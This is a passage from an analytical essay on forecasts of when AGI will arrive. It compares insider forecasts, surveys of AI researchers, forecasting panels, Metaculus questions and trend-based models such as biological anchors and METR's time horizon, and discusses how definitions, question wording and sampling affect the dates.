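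If the trend of one doubling every four months continued, a gap of that size would cause little delay. AI would close even a hundredfold gap, which is about seven doublings, in a little over two years. Naam's more serious point is that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Researchers may have been giving the models harder and messier jobs as the models improved, which would hold the figure down. But the data come from AI companies, so Patel can't dismiss them by saying that AI is weak in other kinds of work.

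Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long expected a slower transition, accepts more of the argument than Naam does. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he thinks a 20% chance is high enough to need a plan.

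Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress himself, worried in his round-up of the November forecasts that some people were overreacting. He considered superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility, but some had begun to treat it as the baseline. He also thought many of the revisions were months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same about their own progress.

### How far to trust insiders

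People inside AI companies can use models that nobody else has seen, and this mattered in 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. Including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration before they looked inside the company, but the insiders had been right about it.

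Company leaders' recent forecasts have also been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that the leaders were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued that AGI would come early, and his comparison covers short forecasts about particular abilities. The same pattern may not hold for Musk's forecast, but if it did, the 21 months he allowed in April 2024 could stretch to 63. That would end in mid-2029, close to the date he had given before he changed his mind.

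The obvious reason to distrust these forecasts is that the people making them have a financial interest in AI. When Musk made his, he was trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI. Morris adds that Musk often gives premature dates for things he is selling, and that he once promised flights to Mars by 2024. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report, and investors pushed them 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI.

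Financial interest can't fully explain the early dates, because some of the earliest come from people who want AI companies to stop or slow down. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now warns against what it is building. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself when he asked for a slowdown that would cost OpenAI money.

These people may share one another's mistakes. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, and one co-author of its report declined a job offer from Anthropic while working on it. Their simultaneous move to earlier dates, after reading the same report, is therefore weaker evidence than if each had changed their forecast independently.

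Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published version of METR's report, saying it could help competitors. OpenAI then released more detailed data and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. These two leading companies have models of similar ability but give quite different pictures of how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Until Anthropic publishes more, OpenAI's figures deserve more weight than they got in November, because outsiders can examine them.

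Patel met this difficulty a month before he shortened his forecast. In an interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he said he had asked an Anthropic employee why he expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The employee said he had inside information. When Patel asked whether it was a new model or a test result, the employee said he couldn't talk about it. The nine months end in July 2027.

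## Surveys of AI researchers

Most of the forecasts in newspapers come from a few dozen well-known people, many of whom run AI companies or have left one. Surveys collect forecasts from thousands of researchers whom journalists rarely quote.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest round, in December 2024, the combined answers of 1,580 researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. The chance that machines could do every *occupation* did not reach 50% until 2098. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). The answers were 21 months old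 by then and predated all of that year's breakthroughs in mathematics.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The two surveys were little more than a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered the survey.

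### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents receive $50. Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation.

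Half of the respondents name years for three given probabilities, and the other half state the chance of the event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's answers is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers. If $F_i(t)$ is the chance that person $i$'s curve gives to HLMI by year $t$, the combined forecast is the plain average

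$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t),$$

and the headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches one half.

An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. A combined forecast of "10% by 2027" could mean that everybody sees a one in ten chance, or that a tenth of the field is certain and the rest think it impossible. The actual answers varied very widely. The 2023 forecast has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues point out that this reflects the larger sample rather than growing agreement.

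Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both take judgement calls, such as the choice of a gamma curve. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it assigns a date even to someone who thinks the event may never happen. It also has to extrapolate for anyone who gives a low chance within 50 years. The 2023 survey's date for full automation was 93 years away, so it must depend on a part of the curve for which many respondents gave no estimate.

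### The survey of 2012–13

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. For the 90% level, 28 respondents answered "never". Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers, which makes the 2075 median earlier than it would otherwise have been.

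Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses from 549 invitations, a 31% response rate, which is higher than in any of Grace's surveys. But 115 of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that one of the two had organised or hosted. The largest group, with 72 responses, had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence, whose participants tend to think that the field should be working towards it. Their median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 29 replied, and their median was 2050.

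The 2022 date passed without a machine that could do most professions, an outcome to which the median respondent had given a 90% chance.

Müller and Bostrom also reported the results of a vote at the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary meeting, where Kurzweil remembers a consensus of 50 years. The organisers had asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never", which suggests they were more sceptical than Kurzweil remembers.

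Respondents to both surveys estimated how soon after HLMI machines would far surpass people. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Grace's median respondent in 2023 gave chances of 10% and 60% over the same periods for a somewhat stricter version, AI vastly better than humans in all professions. Most researchers therefore don't expect superintelligence to follow HLMI immediately, although the company heads who give the earliest dates often do.

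### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

In 2023, respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one large task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour therefore can't come later than HLMI, and might come slightly earlier.

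Differences between respondents can't explain the gap between 2047 and 2116, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random. The wording did differ in one respect, as only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. But someone who saw an even chance of HLMI by 2047 without disruption would move that date to 2116 only if they thought a long interruption very likely.

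The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before dating full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and date that too, which made it hard to give full automation an earlier date. People who answered the HLMI question had no such job in mind and may have pictured the tasks they do at a computer. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and nobody appears to have settled the matter by asking the HLMI question after the same list of jobs.

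Even within the HLMI question, the forecast depended on the wording. Respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found the same inconsistency in answers from 2016. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of mastering an image classification task said 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%. He compares this with opinion polls in which support for a policy depends on which of two synonyms the pollster uses. People without a settled view make one up on the spot, and small cues affect their answers.

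Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area of AI had made since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward.

| How the date was obtained in October 2023 | Date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, naming years for given probabilities | 2040 |
| Progress in the respondent's own area, projected forward | 2042 |
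| HLMI, both versions combined | 2047 |
| HLMI, giving probabilities for set years | 2057 |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 |

All five dates come from one survey, taken over three weeks. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* used one of them in its headline, but "AI experts don't expect machines to do every job until 2116" would have been just as accurate.

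Adamczewski tried to get around the problem by pooling the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. In his analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation of either tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the experts' uncertainty better than any single year would.

The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. Both forecasts moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and question wording can't explain those shifts because it stayed the same from round to round. Even so, the forecast for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, even though AI improved a great deal in that time, so a shift of a decade or two in that forecast may not mean much.

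### Who answers, and who is never asked

The response rate has fallen from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and then 10% in later surveys. A low rate matters little if the people who decline hold similar views to those who reply. To find out whether they do, AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't answered in 2023.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, they expected HLMI significantly earlier than researchers who had studied in North America. If everyone invited had responded, the forecast date would therefore have been slightly earlier. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up about 10% of those invited and roughly 7% of respondents. Even if women's average estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047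 were 20 percentage points lower than men's, correcting for their lower response rate would change the combined forecast by less than a point.

People with strong views on AI risk could also distort the results, since some of them know about the survey and look forward to it. But only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached the last page. Grace's checks focus on the questions about human extinction, where critics had suspected bias, so they are less informative about the forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues worry that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve.

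The most important gap in AI Impacts' surveys is probably that they under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and those companies have been publishing less at the venues it uses. Their staff seem less sceptical of explosive growth than academics are. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found this difference in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The surveys are therefore likely to give later dates than the field as a whole would.

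Most respondents in each round are also new. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so part of any shift could come from a change in who replied. LEAP, the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. The change in respondents probably matters little for the large shift in 2023. Grace and colleagues added four venues that year, but respondents from those venues had similar opinions to everyone else.

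A much smaller poll gives some idea of researchers' current views. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk") reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore about 2029 to 2031. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition leaves out physical work and cost, so the difference from 2042 does not show that researchers' forecasts have dropped by more than ten years.

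Some of the poll's answers are also in tension with each other. 52% of respondents said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 of the 103 must have held this view while also believing that AGI was already here or would arrive within five years.

### How the narrower predictions turned out

Grace has also asked about narrower tasks, and many of those forecast dates have passed, though nobody can check the HLMI forecasts yet. In June 2023 Alexander reviewed 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. He counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late, and judged that the respondents had got the pace of progress "just right". For example, they had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he dated that achievement to the same year. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best players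 of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

Alexander admitted that the grading was hard and subjective, and his two tables disagree. In his table for the 2016 survey, AI can already transcribe accented speech as well as a person and build a 3D model of a scene from a video, but in his table for the 2022 survey it can do neither. Under the stricter grading, AI had managed only four tasks before the dates forecast in 2016. It had missed eight of the dates, if half-year delays and overdue tasks it still hadn't managed both count. That looks more like optimism than good calibration.

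Alexander marked whether AI had done each task, but Grace and colleagues ask when it will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Few laboratories have a reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so the lack of a champion program doesn't show that the respondents were wrong. The StarCraft milestone also specifies that a program must play from video of the screen, so one that received its data directly from the game wouldn't count.

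The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same list. AI reached nine of the milestones before the dates they forecast and none after, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range. AI had already done some of these tasks when they answered. For example, a program beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, but the respondents forecast that milestone for 2027.

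Asking people to predict things that had already happened may have been unfair, since they could reasonably have assumed that the question meant something harder. But Alexander's judges also decided that ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, had met five milestones that were still unmet when the respondents answered. The respondents had forecast that those would take between four and ten years.

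Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had learned nothing new and stood by their forecasts. The 2016 guesses happened to fit the progress that followed, but the very similar guesses made in 2022 did not.

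Nobody seems to have regraded the full list since then, but the worst errors were clear by late 2026. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected this by 2037. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. By then, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the forecasts were at least 40 and 11 years too late. AI has almost certainly also matched the best students in the undergraduate mathematics contest the Putnam, a milestone the 2016 respondents expected in 2051.

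Adding those two to Alexander's original count makes eight dates that were too late and six that were too early. Nine more milestones that he had marked as open had a 2016 forecast of 2026, including a Top 40 song, assembling any Lego set and a two-legged robot that beats the best human runners in a 5-kilometre race. Any of these that AI hasn't achieved by the end of the year will count as predicted too early, so the totals could still end up fairly even. That balance would be misleading, because the count gives a one-year error about sorting lists of numbers the same weight as a 40-year error about mathematics.

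The 2022 respondents deserve more credit on this point than Alexander gave them. Before ChatGPT existed, they had already moved the theorem forecast 29 years earlier and the Putnam forecast 24 years earlier. Both were large corrections in the right direction, but Alexander treated them as outliers when he calculated how far the dates had shifted.

Since 2022, AI has mostly progressed faster than researchers expected. Todd found the same of AI experts' forecasts in his October 2026 comparison. This is a weak reason to suspect that 2042 is also too late. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. If they could barely put 32 small tasks in order, their date for all tasks together deserves little confidence, even after correcting for past errors.

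Accuracy about the near future also doesn't show whose long-range forecast to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey by the website AI Digest, whose respondents were not all AI researchers. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

### "Thousands of predictions"

Some press stories cite AIMultiple, a technology research firm whose compilation covers thousands of predictions of AGI or the singularity. Most of these must come from surveys, with each respondent counted as one prediction, because very few people have published a dated forecast of their own. Müller and Bostrom's survey and the first three rounds of Grace's together supply 4,038 predictions.

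Even that figure is too high, since more than a thousand of the 2023 respondents never saw the HLMI question. Pooling the surveys also mixes Müller and Bostrom's easier-to-meet definition of HLMI with Grace's, and opinions from 2012 with opinions from after ChatGPT. Headlines about Grace's survey and headlines about thousands of predictions are mostly about the same researchers.

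## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Unlike Grace's surveys, forecasting panels and platforms question the same people repeatedly or let them revise their forecasts at any time. They also define in advance what will count as the event and score the forecasts against outcomes.

Prediction platforms have a good record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, not decades.

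### LEAP's date of 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys that began in the summer of 2025. Its panellists are AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AGI in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

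The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that person does. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

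It is easy to lose that "if". Once the 20% chance of no AGI this century is included, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%.$$

By the same calculation, the probability of AGI is 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the calculation multiplies medians from two separate answers. But it would be wrong to report that experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050.

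These dates fall between Grace's 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, and both should make its date earlier. But the definition covers "every" occupation, which seems to make people think of the hardest one and would make the date later.

Unusually, the question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists. This avoids relying on a test that might prove too easy, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. The panel is due to run for only three years, so it isn't clear who would vote in 2050.

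A similar question design led to a mistake in the reporting of LEAP's first results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Someone who expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that a majority won't. The Institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

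The Institute has published at least two later waves. Wave 9 covered catastrophic risks, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which covered possible benefits such as longer lives. The AGI dates from Wave 8 therefore appear to be LEAP's latest, and they predate AI's mathematical breakthroughs in the autumn.

In Wave 1 and Wave 8 of LEAP, nine months apart, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Despite rapid AI progress between the two waves, about three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

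### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, has had two AGI questions open since 2020. The easier one is by a user called Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
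- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces the rules of the harder question, which omits the word "weakly". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges are told to ask difficult questions and may send pictures and audio. It must also control a robot well enough to build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and do well on programming problems like those used in job interviews.

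Language models can now do the exam and programming parts of the stronger version, and the pronoun puzzles and SAT questions in the weaker one. Both dates therefore depend mostly on when someone stages a suitable Turing test and when an AI completes one other task, which is playing a video game in the weaker version and assembling a model car in the stronger one. A company could have very capable AI and no particular reason to try either task.

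### How the Metaculus dates have moved

| When recorded | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet asked |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
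| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecasts fell fastest before 2024. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for weakly general AI had dropped from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. By December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was almost a year later than January 2026. January 2026 has since passed with the question still open.

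The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 by August and June 2033 by late October. In the most recent copy, from between late July and late October 2026, the forecast was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

Over about a year and a half, the forecast date moved seven months later, while AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected. The most likely explanation is that the crowd's forecast in early 2025 was too soon, although some of the crowd had also changed. The question had about 1,500 forecasters then and has about 1,900 now.

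Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, it is odd for forecasters to expect superintelligence before general AI, which has to be able to build a model car. Most of them probably answered each question without checking it against the others.

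### The 2022 tournament and Samotsvety

Four years before LEAP's Wave 8, superforecasters expected AGI much later. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and debated them in teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants gave the questions much more thought than survey respondents do.

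One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. The experts' figure for 2050 was 45.5%, but no more than 15 experts answered, and only five of those specialised in AI.

Another question listed concrete tests much like those on Metaculus, but with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system that could pass them all, and experts gave 2046.

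Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records on other questions, expected AGI far sooner. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts on various topics. This definition is easier to meet than LEAP's because it has no condition about cost or commercial release.

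| Forecasters | When asked | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | | about 40% | 80% |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | | a little over 40% | 80% |

The definitions differ except in the two pairs of rows from the same study, and the LEAP figures for 2050 include the 80% condition. Samotsvety and the tournament superforecasters, who both had good records on short-term questions, finished less than three months apart, with ChatGPT's release in between. One group's probability for 2030 was 31 times the other's, a gap that is hard to attribute entirely to wording.

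But wording mattered a lot within the tournament. After it ended, the Institute sent participants a questionnaire that defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 20.5% superforecasters had given Bostrom's AGI by 2050. The questionnaire didn't reward accuracy and more people answered it, but the most likely reason for the lower figure is that, as in Grace's surveys, thinking about replacing every worker led people to predict later dates.

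### How the same groups did on nearer questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the forecasts about AI had been inaccurate. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the relevant experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

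They made the same kind of mistake on three well-known tests of language models:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A reader who had trusted both groups equally should favour the experts by nearly four to one based on the Olympiad result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows would give about 65 to one, but that is far too strong, because a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, explains most of the results in the table.

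The superforecasters, like the experts, were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

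LEAP's panellists have since underestimated AI too. In Wave 8, they forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from an actual 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

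Extending the trend would have done better here as well. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is one doubling every seven months. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours at the end of the year. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had forecast six hours, and in late October he thought this was on track.

Todd's forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate, although he was more optimistic than most of the panel. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the prize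 problems by 2040. This happened in September 2026.

Even after that, forecasters were slow to adjust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

### Are the distant dates too late?

Todd expected AI to take a little over five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, but it came close in 13 months, nearly five times as fast. If LEAP's AGI forecast were wrong by the same factor, its median would move from 2050 to the early 2030s.

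Nothing justifies carrying the factor over so directly. FrontierMath problems have definite answers, so a company can train a model on similar problems and check its answers automatically. LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in *every* office occupation, including those where good work is hard to define or takes months to judge. Its arrival date therefore depends on the slowest occupation, and would not move if the most easily measured abilities improved five times faster than expected while the hardest improved on schedule.

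The forecasters' record on the wider economy supports this reply. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Someone looking only at mathematics would have expected much more disruption than there has been.

But the reply is weaker than it was a year ago, because people are also using AI more than the forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they were already earning at a rate of more than $100 billion a year by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. These errors are much smaller than the ones about mathematics, but they are also underestimates. Todd had also expected a gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights,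 but in mathematics, at least, AI crossed it within months.

The tournament's teams had a similar argument in 2022. Members who expected AGI soon were extending recent trends, while those who expected it later pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions, and many doubted that larger versions of existing models would be enough. One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". The sceptics were right about the failed predictions, but they gave them too much weight relative to what models could already do at the time.

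Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts are right. Epoch AI found that it didn't distinguish people who expected HLMI early from those who expected it late, and the Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and forecasts of existential risk.

The misses in near-term forecasts therefore justify moving the long-term dates earlier, though nobody knows how to calculate by how much. Superforecasters as a group seem to have started moving theirs. In 2022 they gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, and LEAP's superforecasters now give about 40% by 2047 under a demanding definition.

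The next large test is in 2030, when the tournament's question about Bostrom resolves. The superforecasters put the chance at 1%, while the Metaculus crowd gives a roughly even chance to its own version of AGI by the end of that year. A reader who had trusted both equally should favour Metaculus by about 50 to one if AGI clearly arrives by then, but the superforecasters by only about two to one if it doesn't.

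## Models that calculate an arrival date

A forecaster can also calculate a date from a measured trend. The simplest version needs three numbers: the present level $L_0$ of something that rises as AI improves, the time $T$ it takes to double, and the level $L$ that the milestone requires. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

$$t = T \times \log_2\frac{L}{L_0}.$$

If the true doubling time is twice what the model assumes, the wait is also twice as long. A mistake about the required level usually matters less, because a level twice as high takes only one more doubling to reach.

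Kurzweil's hardware extrapolation had this form. Newer models use more direct measures of AI performance, but forecasters still have to decide what level would count as reaching a milestone that nobody has yet seen.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model. Kurzweil had estimated how much computing it takes to run a brain, whereas Cotra estimated how much it would take to train a neural network with comparable abilities, using several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. The lowest anchor put the requirement at about the amount of computing a brain does while growing up, and the highest at the amount done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra then projected the price of computing, how much companies would spend on it, and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let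 the same computing achieve more. The model's central estimate was around 2050.

Scott Alexander later checked the inputs in a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra had been close on the price of computing and companies' willingness to spend, and so had more or less predicted the data-centre boom. But Cotra had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at 30% a year when it turned out to be 200%. Cotra had based that estimate mainly on one paper about an image-recognition network called AlexNet.

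An error like that compounds. At 30% a year, algorithms take 26 years to become a thousand times more efficient, and at 200% they take just over six. The error was large enough to move the arrival date by decades, yet people were arguing about the brain and evolution.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon doesn't use the brain as a reference point. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable. To solve this problem, METR combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale, the time a human expert needs. The easiest set had 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. The hardest had research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. The main time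 horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and a stricter version requires 80%.

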